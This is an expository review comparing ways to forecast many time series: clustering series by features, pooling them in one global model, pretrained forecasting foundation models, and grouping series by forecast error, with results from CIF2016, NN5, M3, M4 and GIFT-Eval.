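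Snob therefore chooses the number of clusters itself, which suited Bandara and colleagues' aim of automatic forecasting. Each cluster also has its own spread for every feature, so Snob depends less than K-means on how the analyst scales the data. But a short message only means that the clusters describe the features well, and neither Snob nor X-means uses information about forecast errors.

Forecasters usually use all of these methods to assign each series to a single cluster. Godahewa and colleagues criticise this as a "hard binary decision", because a series near a boundary may get the wrong model and cannot benefit from the other one.

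### Results on CIF2016

The September 2018 revision of the preprint by Bandara and colleagues compares three versions of their LSTM on CIF2016: one with a network for each cluster, one with a network for each forecast horizon, and one with a single network for all 72 series. It also tests the per-cluster and single-network versions on NN5, where every series has the same horizon. The revision uses rolling-origin tests as well as the competitions' single test periods, so it offers some evidence from other cut-off dates.

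| Mean sMAPE (%) | One network per cluster | One network per horizon | One network for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIF2016, fixed origin | 10.53 | 10.61 | 10.69 |
| CIF2016, rolling origin | 9.95 | 9.80 | 11.10 |
| NN5, fixed origin | 21.66 | – | 23.46 |
| NN5, rolling origin | 23.38 | – | 23.89 |

On the competition's own test, clustering gave the lowest mean sMAPE, but it beat the single network by only 0.16 percentage points, or 1.5% of the error. The variants did not differ significantly (p = 0.80).

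The single network had a lower median sMAPE and a lower mean MASE (0.83 against 0.89 with clusters), and the two tied on median MASE at 0.59. Since clustering improved the mean sMAPE but not the median, the improvement probably came from a minority of series with large percentage errors and not from better forecasts across the collection.

The comparison with the single network also mixes several changes. Bandara and colleagues clustered only the 57 series with a 12-month horizon and left out the 15 with a 6-month horizon, so the clustered version separated the series by horizon before it used any features. The single network also had a shorter input window, probably because one window length had to work for every series and the shortest have only 22 months of data. Its higher error could come from having less history.

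The network-per-horizon version is a better baseline for judging the features. Using one network per horizon accounts for half of the improvement, lowering the error from 10.69 to 10.61, and clustering lowers it further to 10.53. If the 15 short-horizon series got the same forecasts in both versions, the gain from clustering averages about 0.10 points across the 57 clustered series.

Even that gain disappears under the rolling origin, where splitting by horizon alone did slightly better than clustering (9.80 against 9.95). Both splits beat the single network by more than a point. An analyst could make the horizon split from the competition's instructions alone. CIF2016 therefore gives some support for treating the two horizons separately, or for using longer input windows, but very little for grouping by features.

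A benefit would also be hard to detect in this collection. Even with only two clusters, each network would train on fewer than 30 of the 57 series on average, and most of the collection is artificial. A larger set of real series might give a different result, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

### Results on NN5

The evidence from NN5 is stronger. One network trained on all 111 cash machines had a mean sMAPE of 23.46. Training a separate network for each cluster reduced it by 7.7%, to 21.66, and the reduction is statistically significant. The comparison is also simpler because the results are not split by horizon.

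But exponential smoothing, a simple local method fitted to each cash machine separately, scored 21.44. The single network was about two points worse, and clustering closed roughly nine tenths of that gap without overtaking exponential smoothing. A bank choosing a method on this test alone would have been sensible not to pool. Each machine had about two years of daily data, far more observations than the retailer has for a product, so local models did not suffer much from a shortage of data.

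The result still supports one part of the argument, that a shared network can do badly on a varied collection of series and do better after clustering. A label such as "cash machine withdrawals" would have put all the series in one group, but grouping them by features separated them by differences that seem to have affected the network's accuracy.

In the rolling-origin test, clustering reduced the error by only 0.51 points, from 23.89 to 23.38, or about 2%. That is less than a third of the improvement in the competition's test period, so part of the original gain may have been particular to those 56 days.

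### The 2020 journal version

Bandara and colleagues published the final version in *Expert Systems with Applications* in 2020. It tests K-means, DBScan and partition around medoids (a form of K-medoids) as well as Snob, so the method depends less on one unusual clustering program. Its figures may differ from those in the preprint.

Bandara and colleagues conclude in that version that their method consistently beats the baseline LSTM on mean sMAPE and beats every other method on CIF2016. The choice of metric matters, because in the preprint the single network had the better mean MASE on the same data. In the highlights of the journal version, they write more cautiously that global models *can* get worse when the series are disparate, and the preprint results fit that statement well.

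### Convolutional networks on M3

In *Localization of Global Forecasting Models with a Clustering Approach*, Abbasimehr and Khodizadeh-Nahari (2025) applied almost the same method to a larger collection, the 1,428 monthly series from M3, with a different kind of network. They used the same 15 features as Godahewa and colleagues and divided the series into two clusters, once with K-medoids and once with spectral clustering, which links similar series in a graph and cuts it where the links are weakest. Like Bandara and colleagues, they took logarithms and removed the seasonal pattern before training.

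Their main model was a temporal convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along the past values of a series. They also tried an attention-based network, which learns how much weight to give each part of the input. Both had an unclustered version.

| Mean sMAPE on M3 (%) | Unclustered | K-medoids | Spectral clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 14.09 | 13.94 | 13.99 |
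| Attention network | 14.69 | 14.51 | 14.35 |

The main comparison is with FFORMA, which came second in the M4 competition and uses features to weight the forecasts of several simple models. FFORMA had an error of 14.51. The best clustered network beat it by 0.57 points, and the unclustered network beat it by 0.42. Nearly three quarters of the advantage therefore came from the network and its preparation of the data, and clustering contributed the other 0.15 points, about 1% of the error.

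Abbasimehr and Khodizadeh-Nahari took the scores for FFORMA and the other competitors from the earlier paper by Godahewa and colleagues instead of running those methods. Differences in tuning or data preparation could therefore affect the 0.57-point gap. They don't affect the comparison between the clustered and unclustered networks, which is the one relevant to whether features help.

Clustering helped the attention network more, by up to 0.34 points, but its best clustered version was still less accurate than the convolutional network without clusters. An analyst with limited time would have gained more by choosing the better network than by grouping the series.

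Clustering also lowered the convolutional network's mean MASE, from 0.918 to 0.894 with K-medoids and 0.898 with spectral clustering. The attention network's mean seems to have fallen from 1.02 to 0.99 with K-medoids and 0.95 with spectral clustering. The published mean for the unclustered attention network is 1.21, which would make the gain much larger, but that figure seems to be a mistake. Averaging the results for M3's six categories, weighted by the number of series in each, gives 1.02, and the same calculation reproduces the two published means for the clustered networks.

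The gains also varied by category. With the convolutional network, spectral clustering cut the sMAPE on financial series from 14.43 to 13.76, while K-medoids raised it on demographic series from 8.62 to 9.02. Both methods made the forecasts for industry series slightly worse. The study has no significance test and uses only the final 18 months of each series, so it is hard to know how many of these differences would recur in another period.

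The meaning of "unclustered" is also unclear here. Abbasimehr and Khodizadeh-Nahari list separate training settings and input windows for each of the six categories, which suggests that they trained each category separately. If so, the unclustered version already used six models, and the study measures what features add to grouping by label. A 1% gain over grouping by label would be more encouraging for features than a 1% gain over a single model for all the series. But neither this study nor the preprint compares its clusters with random groups of the same size, so some of the gain may come from training more models.

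Spectral clustering did cut the time in their test from 386 seconds to 176, which includes 27 seconds to compute the features and less than a second to cluster them. They attribute the saving to training the clusters in parallel.

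## The case for training one model on all series

The clustering studies above kept the network's design much the same and changed which series it learned from. Montero-Manso and Hyndman would instead keep all the series in one pool and change the model.

### Why one model can match a thousand

Suppose the retailer has fitted 1,000 local models and lists each product's complete sales history beside its local forecast. If no two histories are identical, the list defines a single function that takes any listed product's history and returns its forecast. Neural networks and high-degree polynomials can approximate such a function to any desired accuracy. This works even if the garden furniture and the printer ink have nothing in common, as long as their sales histories differ.

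The list still works if two products have identical histories, because a local method that receives the same 36 numbers twice fits the same model and returns the same forecast. In ordinary regression, two products can have the same inputs but need different predictions. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of pooling ice cream and umbrella sales with temperature as the only input. A hot day should mean high ice cream sales and low umbrella sales, and no single function of temperature can predict both. Adding each product's own past sales to the inputs removes the problem.

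This proves that a suitable function exists, but it doesn't help anyone find it. Writing the list requires the local forecasts, so the list can't improve on them, and it gives no forecast for a history that isn't on it.

A model with a short memory may also be unable to represent the function. Suppose two products had the same sales in each of the last 12 months but different sales the year before. A pooled model that uses only the last 12 months must give them the same forecast, even though local models fitted to the full histories can give them different ones. Montero-Manso and Hyndman conclude that a global model needs a longer memory than the local models it replaces.

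For the retailer's two kinds of product, with multipliers of 0.9 and 0.1, a longer memory alone recovers only part of the accuracy lost by pooling. If each month's sales depend only on the previous month's, and every product's sales are scaled to a variance of 1, separate models for the two kinds leave errors with an average variance of 0.59, while the pooled model with its multiplier of 0.5 leaves 0.75. Letting the pooled linear model use any number of past months lowers this to 0.69, which closes about a third of the gap. Closing more of it takes a nonlinear model, which can change the multiplier from one product to another.

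### What each extra group costs

Training error makes a model look better than it is, because the analyst chose the parameters that made that error small. Montero-Manso and Hyndman use a standard result to limit how misleading it can be. Take a single function that nobody has tuned, with errors between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its average error over $n$ independent examples differs from its expected error by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. If the analyst picks one function from a set $\mathcal{H}$, the chance that any of them is that far off is at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ times as large, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of functions in the set. Setting this chance equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

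$$E_{\text{out}}<E_{\text{in}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}|+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $E_{\text{in}}$ is the training error and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the expected error on new data.

Now take $K$ series, each worth $N$ independent examples, so that $n=NK$, and split them into $G$ groups. If each group chooses between three functions, there are $3^G$ possible combinations for the whole collection. In general the number of combinations is the product of the groups' separate choices, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

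$$E_{\text{out}}<E_{\text{in}}+\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{g=1}^{G}\log|\mathcal{H}_g|+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}.$$

This is the bound for local models when $G=K$ and for a single global model when $G=1$. Each extra group adds a term under the square root while the number of examples stays the same, but the training error can fall because each group has its own function. By this reasoning, a split is worthwhile if it lowers the training error by more than it raises the square root.

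The number of parameters gives a rough size for $\mathcal{H}$. A computer usually stores each parameter in 64 bits, so a model with $p$ parameters can be any of $2^{64p}$ functions, and $\log|\mathcal{H}|$ is about $44p$. The retailer's 36 months are too short for a model that uses 100 past months (100 lags), so suppose instead that each of the 1,000 products has ten years of data, worth 50 independent examples. With $\delta$ at 0.05, the square root comes to the following:

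| Models | Parameters | Allowance for overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 local models, 12 lags | 13,000 | 2.40 |
| Ten groups, 12 lags | 130 | 0.24 |
| One pool, 12 lags | 13 | 0.08 |
| One pool, 100 lags | 101 | 0.21 |

Errors can't exceed 1, so an allowance of 2.40 guarantees nothing about the local models. The bound covers the worst case and is very loose, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman use it only to compare methods. By that comparison, ten groups with a short memory and one pool with a long memory have about the same risk of overfitting, so the analyst should prefer whichever fits the training data better. The single model could also have 13,000 parameters, enough for a fair-sized neural network, before its allowance matched that of the local models.

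The figure for ten groups assumes that the analyst fixed the groups without looking at the sales data, for instance by product category. There are $10^{1000}$ ways to assign 1,000 products to ten groups, and if the analyst uses the sales data to choose among them, the bound has to cover them all, which raises the allowance from 0.24 to 0.28. Montero-Manso and Hyndman leave clustering out of their analysis because the number of possible partitions makes a worst-case bound useless in general. Feature-based grouping probably needs a smaller allowance than the worst case, since k-means doesn't search for the partition with the lowest forecast error.

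The bound also assumes that the series are independent. Christmas and recessions affect all the retailer's products, so 1,000 of them contain less than 1,000 times the information in one. The bound also applies only to the average error over the whole collection. For any one product, a local model of the same form has a better worst case, because its parameters only have to fit that product. A manager who cares mainly about one bestseller may have good reason to model it separately.

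### Longer memory and more flexible models on real data

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested these ideas with deliberately simple models. They fitted one linear model to all 617 monthly series of M1, a forecasting competition from the 1980s, and increased the number of past months (lags) it used one at a time. With about 25 lags, it beat exponential smoothing, ARIMA (a family of linear models from which software selects and fits one for each series) and the Theta method, another simple local forecaster. The pooled model needed 25 parameters, compared with about 1,600 for all the ARIMA models combined.

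The error fell by almost 30% when the number of lags rose from 12 to 13. With 13 lags, a model can take last month's sales and add the change between the same two months a year earlier. The retailer's model has 12 lags, so it needs one more to do this.

On M3's monthly series, the pooled linear model kept improving as its memory grew to the longest that the shortest series allowed, but it stayed well behind the local methods. Adding squares and cubes of past values lowered the error, and a small neural network came close to the local methods. Using a more complex model didn't always help, since regression trees did worse than the linear model.

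Longer memory made the forecasts worse in two collections, monthly sales of car parts and weekly profits on individual products at a retailer. Both contain many intermittent series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman have no good explanation for why longer memory hurt. A pooled model with a very short memory still beat the local methods on both collections by a wide margin. So a retailer with many slow-selling products might benefit from pooling them, but should check how many lags to use.

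The most interesting case is the NN5 cash machine data, where Bandara and colleagues' LSTM needed clusters to do nearly as well as a local method. On the same 111 series, Montero-Manso and Hyndman's single linear model, with a long enough memory, beat all three local methods they tried. Perhaps the cash machines weren't too varied to share a model, and the LSTM wasn't using enough of the past. But the two studies used different error measures and different local methods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

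In these tests, local models usually had lower training errors than the pooled ones but lost more accuracy on new data, as the bound predicts. The partition experiment is consistent with this explanation, since splitting the series into random groups can only help if the single model was too simple.

### Features as inputs

An analyst who believes in features can still train a single model, by giving it the features as extra inputs alongside past sales. For the two kinds of product, let $x$ be how far last month's sales were above normal and $f$ the product's first autocorrelation. A pooled model of the form

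$$\text{forecast}=(b+d f)\,x$$

can set $b$ to 0 and $d$ to 1. Its multiplier is then 0.9 for the first kind and 0.1 for the second, so it matches the two separate models exactly. The multiplication matters here. If $f$ were simply added to the forecast, it would move every forecast for a product up or down by a fixed amount and leave the multiplier at 0.5. A neural network can learn such products of inputs for itself, but in a linear model the analyst has to include them.

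Grouping is a special case of this. If the extra inputs are yes-or-no indicators of group membership, and the analyst multiplies each one by every lag, least squares gives the same forecasts as fitting a separate linear model to each group. Numerical features remove the hard boundaries between groups, so a product with an autocorrelation of 0.5 gets a multiplier of 0.5 instead of being assigned to a group. Training can also discount a noisy or irrelevant feature, whereas k-means gives every rescaled feature equal weight.

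The drawback is that the model needs more parameters. With 18 features, each multiplied by each of 12 lags, the retailer's linear model grows from 13 parameters to 247, compared with 130 for ten groups. The original 36 months of data still provide nearly 100 training examples per parameter. The analyst must also be careful about which months go into the features. A feature computed from all 36 months includes months that are targets in many of the training examples, so the model may give the feature too much weight.

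Montero-Manso and Hyndman tried this on the whole of M4, whose series range from hourly to yearly. The shortest series limited them to 12 lags. They compared a single model, a separate model for each frequency (such as one for all the monthly series), and a single network that received the frequency and the *tsfeatures* features as inputs. All forecasts were one step ahead.

| MASE on the full M4 collection | Linear model | Neural network |
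|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.928 | 0.815 |
| One model per frequency | 0.856 | 0.763 |
| One model with features as inputs | – | 0.760 |

Separate models for each frequency cut the network's error by 6%, and features as inputs cut it by 7%, slightly beating the best local method, ARIMA, at 0.762. The two approaches are practically tied. The inputs included much more than frequency, so if anything the test favoured the single network. The test also didn't include groups formed on the features themselves. It does show that a plain pooled model with a short memory can do badly on a very mixed collection, and that giving the model features that describe each series can fix this without splitting the pool.

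The best-known comparison with feature-based groups is *Investigating the accuracy of cross-learning time series forecasting methods* (Semenoglou, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021), whose results Tseng (2023) reviews in *Learning with Subset Stacking for Timeseries*. Semenoglou and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network on M4's monthly series. One version used features as inputs, and another trained a separate model on each feature-based cluster. The network with features as inputs was more accurate than the clustered version and every other method they developed. This is the most direct evidence against feature-based grouping so far, because both versions could use features but only the clustered one split the pool. However, it comes from one collection, whose 48,000 monthly series are plenty for training a flexible network, while the retailer has only 1,000.

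Tseng also built a hybrid that grouped series by k-means on 41 features, trained one model per cluster, and used a final model to combine the cluster forecasts according to how close each series was to each cluster. It beat the Theta method on only one of M4's six frequencies. Theta is a local method, so this result doesn't show whether the clusters were better or worse than a single pool, but combining forecasts across clusters was not enough to make the hybrid competitive.

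### Models trained on almost everything

Foundation models are the most extreme form of pooling. A company trains one large network on a huge, mixed collection of series, and other people then use it on their own data without retraining, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Nobody sorts the series into groups, and the collection needn't include the retailer's own sales. Google's TimesFM-3 has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion real and artificial time points (Jain and Sen, 2026, *TimesFM-3*). That is about 3,000 points per parameter, while the retailer's local models had fewer than two examples per parameter.

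Developers compare these models on public benchmarks. GIFT-Eval has 97 forecasting tasks from 23 datasets, with frequencies from seconds to years, and *t0* (2026) calls it the standard benchmark for pretrained models. GIFT-Eval reports errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last season's values, so a score of 0.67 means errors about a third smaller than that forecast's. These ratios aren't comparable with ordinary MASE values. It also reports CRPS, which measures error across the whole range of outcomes a model predicts. Another benchmark, fev-bench, has 100 tasks and gives a skill score, the percentage by which a model improves on the seasonal naive forecast.

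The scores below come from The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) and from *Timestral* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the French company Mistral.

| Model | GIFT-Eval MASE (relative) | GIFT-Eval CRPS (relative) | fev-bench skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0-beta | 0.687 | 0.474 | 46.7 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.667 | 0.456 | 48.7 |
| t0-gamma | 0.661 | 0.452 | 49.4 |
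| Timestral-209M | below 0.661 | below 0.452 | above 49.4 |

TimesFM-3 led when Google released it at the end of August 2026. By mid-October, Timestral had overtaken it with 209 million parameters, about two thirds as many as TimesFM-3. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) ranks Timestral first among zero-shot models on the GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME benchmarks.

One set of parameters can forecast a very mixed collection well. The implications for grouping are less clear, because the scores compare each model with the seasonal naive forecast and not with models trained on groups of the same data. A high average score also doesn't mean that one model is best for every kind of series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) breaks the errors down by eight structural groups of series. On GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks, TimesFM-3 beat the seasonal naive forecast by at least 30% in all eight,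 which is good evidence that it doesn't do well on some kinds of series by doing badly on others. But on the medium-horizon tasks, its error in one group was 17% higher than that of Amazon's Chronos-2, an older model. An analyst could gain some accuracy on those tasks by choosing different pretrained models for different kinds of series, without training anything.

### Simple patterns that pretrained models miss

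Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested three pretrained models, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, on artificial series with 28 kinds of pattern. Some patterns, such as straight lines and regular waves, were so simple that a near-perfect forecast should be easy. All three models pulled their forecasts of trends and cycles towards the historical average and forecast exponential growth poorly. On trends and cycles, the true values swung about 1.9 times as much as the forecasts from Chronos-2 and Toto, and 2.2 times as much as those from Moirai.

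They then fine-tuned Chronos-2, training it further on chosen data. Fine-tuning on exponential series alone cut its percentage error on them by more than half, so the network's design doesn't prevent it from forecasting exponential growth. Fine-tuning on all 28 kinds at once barely helped, with a median improvement in percentage error of under 5%, because improving on some patterns made it worse on others. This resembles the retailer's compromise multiplier of 0.5 and suggests that separate copies of the model for separate kinds of series might do better. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture, although they accept that longer fine-tuning might remove it. They didn't test TimesFM-3, Timestral or t0-beta, so it's unknown whether the newest models have the same weakness.

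*Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (Cherif, 2026) found a similar bias in two small versions of the original Chronos. The better version's forecasts rose only 80% as fast as the true trend on artificial series with a straight-line trend, and 36% as fast on those with exponential growth. If a product's sales grow by 10 units a month, a forecast that grows by 8 is about 24 units too low after a year. Exponential smoothing with a trend matched both slopes almost exactly.

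This caution is useful when a trend is weak and might not last. Cherif divided 36 real series at a trend strength of 0.82, using the same formula as *tsfeatures*. Chronos won on 78% of the series below that value and 44% of those above it. On weak trends, its advantage over exponential smoothing was especially large (a MASE of 0.98 against 1.67), but Cherif's exponential smoothing model always included a trend, which is a poor choice for series without one. Chronos's error was 17% lower than the Theta method's on weak trends and 7% lower on strong ones.

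So strength of trend still carries some information about which model to use, even when the model was trained on a huge collection. Acting on that information is harder. Cherif built a rule to choose the model for each series, but on datasets not used to set the rule, it did no better than using Chronos every time.

### Choosing which series a model reads together

The first pretrained models forecast each series from its own past alone. Several newer ones can also use related series at prediction time, so someone has to decide which series to supply. Chronos-2 combines these series through a mechanism called group attention (*Chronos-2*, 2025). The model cuts each series into patches, which are short runs of consecutive values. Its layers alternate between combining the patches within a single series and combining the patches of all the series in a group at the same point in time.

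A group can be a single series, in which case the model forecasts from that series' own history. It can also be a set of products from the same source, in which case the model uses all their histories for every forecast. The analyst sets the groups with labels, and *Chronos-2* (2026), a later paper on the same model, explains that changing the labels is enough to switch between the two. Because the parameters stay the same, a bad grouping can't reduce the model's training data, and the retailer could try ten groupings without training anything.

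The choice of series matters more when the model makes good use of its inputs. Ghoroghchian and colleagues found that adding the related series in GIFT-Eval lowered Chronos-2's relative MASE from 0.81 to 0.77, improved Toto's by about 1%, and left Moirai's at 0.93. They also gave the models a second series that was an exact copy of the target shifted in time, revealing the target's future. On random walks, this lowered Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of a naive forecast.

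They found the same weakness with real data from two gauges on the Delaware River, where changes upstream reach the lower gauge about 14 hours later. Adding the upstream readings cut the error of a linear model with 840 parameters by 24%, but cut Chronos-2's error by only 6%. TimesFM-3 may make better use of related series. Jain and Sen report that its average rank improved on all three benchmarks when it was given related series, although part of that gain may come from inputs known in advance, such as planned promotions. But t0-beta came third on GIFT-Eval in The Forecasting Company's comparison, although it forecasts each series only from that series' own past.

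The series that are most useful as extra inputs when forecasting a given series may not be the ones that features would group with it. Montero-Manso and Hyndman distinguish between series that follow the same kind of pattern, which can share a model, and series that move together, which can help forecast one another. Sales of ice cream cones help to forecast sales of ice cream because the same hot week raises both. Strength of trend and strength of seasonality describe the kind of pattern but don't measure whether two products' sales rise in the same week. Product category or the correlation between two products' sales is probably a better guide for choosing these inputs.

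Features could be more useful when histories are short. *Chronos-2* (2025) suggests that sharing information across series helps most when some have little past data, or when the data differ considerably from the training collection. A model could use older products with similar patterns to forecast a new one. But the new product's own features would be missing or unreliable, so the analyst would probably have to group it with other products by category.

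## The case for grouping by forecast error instead of features

An analyst can cluster series by their features before choosing a forecasting model, so she gets the same groups whether she then trains a linear model or a large neural network. But the two models may work best with different groups. A linear model with a short memory needs products with multipliers of 0.9 and 0.1 in separate groups, while separating them might only leave a flexible network with less training data.

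Smyl (2017), who also co-wrote the feature-based study with Bandara and Bergmeir, called clustering the obvious way to get specialised models in *Ensemble of Specialized Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, but noted that a standard distance between series may have little to do with forecasting performance. Ren and Wu (2025) add in *Boosting global time series forecasting models* that clustering on the data alone can separate series that one model could have handled. The alternative is to fit some models first, then group the series by those models' errors.

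### Moving each series to its best model

*Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models*, by López-Oriona, Montero-Manso and Vilar, sets out the simplest version. Montero-Manso had earlier argued for a single pool with Hyndman. The method has five steps:

1. Choose the number of groups, $K$, and the number of lags, and assign the series to groups at random.
2. Fit one global model to the training months of each group.
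3. Forecast the validation months of every series with all $K$ models, and move the series to the group whose model has the lowest mean absolute error.
4. Refit the models to the new groups and return to step 3, until no series moves.
5. Refit each final model on the training and validation months together.

Suppose the retailer starts with two groups and holds back the last six months for validation. The errors below are invented and are in units per month.

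| Product | Starting group | Error with model A | Error with model B | New group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden chairs | A | 12 | 15 | A |
| Printer ink | A | 9 | 6 | B |
| Sunscreen | B | 14 | 20 | A |
| Notebooks | B | 5 | 4 | B |

Printer ink and sunscreen swap groups, and the total error falls from 45 units to 36. Sunscreen has the largest errors because it sells the most. This doesn't affect the assignments, since the method only compares errors on the same product.

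Models trained on random groups can still sort products because random groups are rarely perfectly balanced. If 52% of the products in group A have a multiplier of 0.9, and 48% of those in group B do, the fitted multipliers are about 0.52 and 0.48. Although this difference is tiny, a product whose validation months fit best with a multiplier well above 0.5 has a lower error with model A, and one that fits best well below 0.5 has a lower error with model B. The first reassignment therefore separates most of the products, and refitting moves the two multipliers towards 0.9 and 0.1.

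The procedure resembles k-means, with a model as the centre of each cluster and forecast error as the distance. Unlike in k-means, the total error can rise from one round to the next, because refitting reduces the squared error on the training months while reassignment reduces the absolute error on the validation months. One step can undo part of the other, and the method can cycle between the same groupings forever. López-Oriona and colleagues therefore stop it when the total hasn't improved for a set number of rounds, and keep the best grouping found.

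### Results on artificial series

López-Oriona and colleagues generated series from three linear rules, so they knew the correct groups. They compared their method with grouping by Bandara and colleagues' features and with a single pool, using linear models throughout. They scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true groups and about 0 for a random grouping. The table shows averages over 200 repetitions for datasets with 20 series per rule.

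| Lags in the rule, length of series | Match, by error | Match, by features | Forecast error, by error | Forecast error, by features | Forecast error, one pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lags, 50 values | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 4 lags, 400 values | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| 12 lags, 100 values | 0.98 | 0.28 | 1.15 | 1.58 | 1.90 |
| 12 lags, 1,000 values | 0.87 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 1.50 | 1.91 |

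Grouping by features helped in all four cases. On the shorter series, it achieved only about a third to two fifths of the improvement from grouping by forecast error, but with 400 values and the simpler rule, it achieved 85%. This fits the earlier point that features are noisy when series are short. The retailer's series, at 36 months, are shorter than any in the table.

The test also put features at a disadvantage in other ways. The artificial series have no trend or seasonal pattern, so several of the features measured only noise. The error-based method, meanwhile, used linear models on data generated by linear rules, with the correct number of groups and lags. When the rules were nonlinear and the models were random forests (averages of many decision trees), the error-based method's match with the true groups never rose above 0.74, even with 1,000 values per series. It still forecast better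 than grouping by features in every nonlinear setting.

Real series don't fall into exactly three types, so López-Oriona and colleagues also multiplied each series' coefficients by its own random number between 0.8 and 1. With 12 lags, 100 values and 20 series per rule, the error-based match barely changed, at 0.97, while the feature-based match fell from 0.28 to 0.11. But the advantage over a single pool shrank from 40% of the forecast error to 21%.

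### Results on real series

The groups can have an obvious meaning, as in a dataset of pedestrian counts from a Melbourne street, which has one series of 24 hourly counts for each of 363 days. With two groups and ten lags, the method mostly separated weekdays from weekends without using the calendar. The error over the last five hours of the day fell from 535 pedestrians an hour with one model to 370 with two. The groups matched the calendar less well with other numbers of lags, so they depend on the model.

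López-Oriona and colleagues then applied the method to ten datasets from the M1, M3 and tourism forecasting competitions, again with linear models. They tested it on the last five values of each series.

| Mean MASE | One pool | Groups by features | Groups by forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 yearly | 2.231 | 2.187 | 2.131 |
| M1 quarterly | 1.233 | 1.181 | 1.139 |
| M1 monthly | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.649 |
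| M3 yearly | 2.065 | 2.061 | 2.012 |
| M3 quarterly | 0.812 | 0.794 | 0.761 |
| M3 monthly | 0.642 | 0.623 | 0.591 |

Neither kind of grouping helped on the remaining M3 dataset, and neither gained much more than 1% on the three tourism datasets. Across all ten datasets, error-based groups lowered the MASE by an average of 3.5% and feature-based groups by 1.2%.

These averages probably overstate how well both methods forecast. The published scores use the best number of groups and lags for each method, apparently chosen on the same five test values used for scoring. One group was among the options, so neither method could do worse than the single pool. This selection also helps a method more if its results vary more between settings.

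The differences in sMAPE are much larger and harder to interpret. On M1's monthly series, the single pool had an sMAPE of 64.8%, feature-based groups 42.9% and error-based groups 16.6%. Local models scored 18.5%, so the single pool had a serious flaw. López-Oriona and colleagues did not rescale the series, and the largest series dominate an unscaled least-squares fit. A constant of 200 units is negligible for a product that sells 100,000 a month, but it ruins the forecasts for one that sells 50. Error-based grouping may have helped partly by separating large series from small ones. Dividing each series by its mean would have fixed that problem without grouping.

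They also mixed M1's yearly series with the M3 series that have no standard frequency, 355 in all, and split them into two groups. Grouping by features recovered which collection each series came from better than grouping by forecast error, with a match of 0.55 against 0.31. But the feature-based groups had a MASE of 2.09, worse than the single pool at 2.02, while the error-based groups had 1.89. In this case the features picked up a real difference between the series, but it didn't help a linear model forecast them.

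### Starting groups and overfitting

Like k-means, the method can settle on a poor grouping after an unlucky start. López-Oriona and colleagues ran it five times on each artificial dataset and kept the run with the lowest total error. Getting stuck might explain why the match with the true groups fell from 0.99 to 0.88 as the series with four lags grew from 50 to 400 values, although they don't discuss this.

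Restarts take little compute with linear models. López-Oriona and colleagues repeated one setting 1,000 times, and a run took 3.6 rounds on average. With neural networks, five starts of four rounds with ten groups would mean training 200 networks, compared with ten for feature-based grouping. Real datasets usually take more rounds than artificial ones.

A more basic problem is that the lowest of several noisy errors tends to be too low. Suppose ten models are equally good for a product, and each model's error, measured over six months of validation, is off by about 10% in either direction. If the noise is independent, the best of the ten will look about 15% better than it is. With two models, the figure is about 6%. In both cases, noise decides which model is chosen and therefore which group the product joins.

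This selection seems to have done little harm in the repeated simulation. From the first round to the fourth, the error used for reassignment fell from 1.35 to 0.82, and the error on later test data fell from 1.98 to 1.21. The reassignment error was about 32% lower than the test error in both rounds. Since the gap was already there in the first round, when the groups were still random, it probably comes mostly from forecasting further ahead in the test.

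However, most of the simulations held back no validation data and reassigned each series by its error on the same values the models had trained on. This is fairly safe for a linear model with a few parameters and many series. But a large neural network could memorise its own group's sales. Each product would then stay in its starting group, because the model trained on its sales would always have the lowest error.

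With separate validation data, the match on the series with 12 lags and 100 values dropped from 0.98 to 0.83, and the forecast error rose from 1.15 to 1.19, still far below the 1.58 from grouping by features. Holding back data would be a bigger problem for the retailer. Reserving six of its 36 months leaves 18 training examples per product instead of 24 while the groups are forming, and those six months may not include Christmas.

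Held-back data also can't help if the future differs from the past. On the yearly and monthly tourism data, splitting the series by forecast error or by features gave worse forecasts than splitting them at random. López-Oriona and colleagues suggest that many of these series behaved differently in the test period.

### The ensemble of specialists

Smyl's ensemble of specialists uses each series to train the few models that forecast it best, rather than just one model as in the method above. Smyl developed it on the 1,428 monthly series of M3, using seven LSTM networks with the same design and inputs. Each network first trains for one pass on a random half of the series. Smyl then measures every network's error on every series, assigns each series to the two networks with the lowest error on it, and runs another training pass.

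After the first round, a network trains on 408 series on average, or two sevenths of the collection. That is twice the 204 it would have if the seven groups did not overlap. Overlap also lets a series near a boundary train both of the networks that suit it. The networks keep what they have learned from one round to the next. A network that does well on a series is likely to train on it again and forecast it better, so small early differences grow into specialities.

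Smyl ranked the networks by their error on the training data and used the last 18 months of each series only to decide when to stop. Godahewa and colleagues generalised the method to other kinds of global model and ranked the models by validation error, which is safer for flexible models but needs more data. They also tuned the number of specialists.

Choosing a single specialist for the final forecast was difficult. Picking the best network for each series with hindsight would have given an sMAPE of 11.5%, but picking the one with the lowest past error gave 14.4%. Averaging each series' two best networks worked better. Smyl also trained one network to recommend a specialist and another to weight the specialists' forecasts, but neither worked. Past errors evidently help predict which network will do best next, but not well enough to rely on one network alone.

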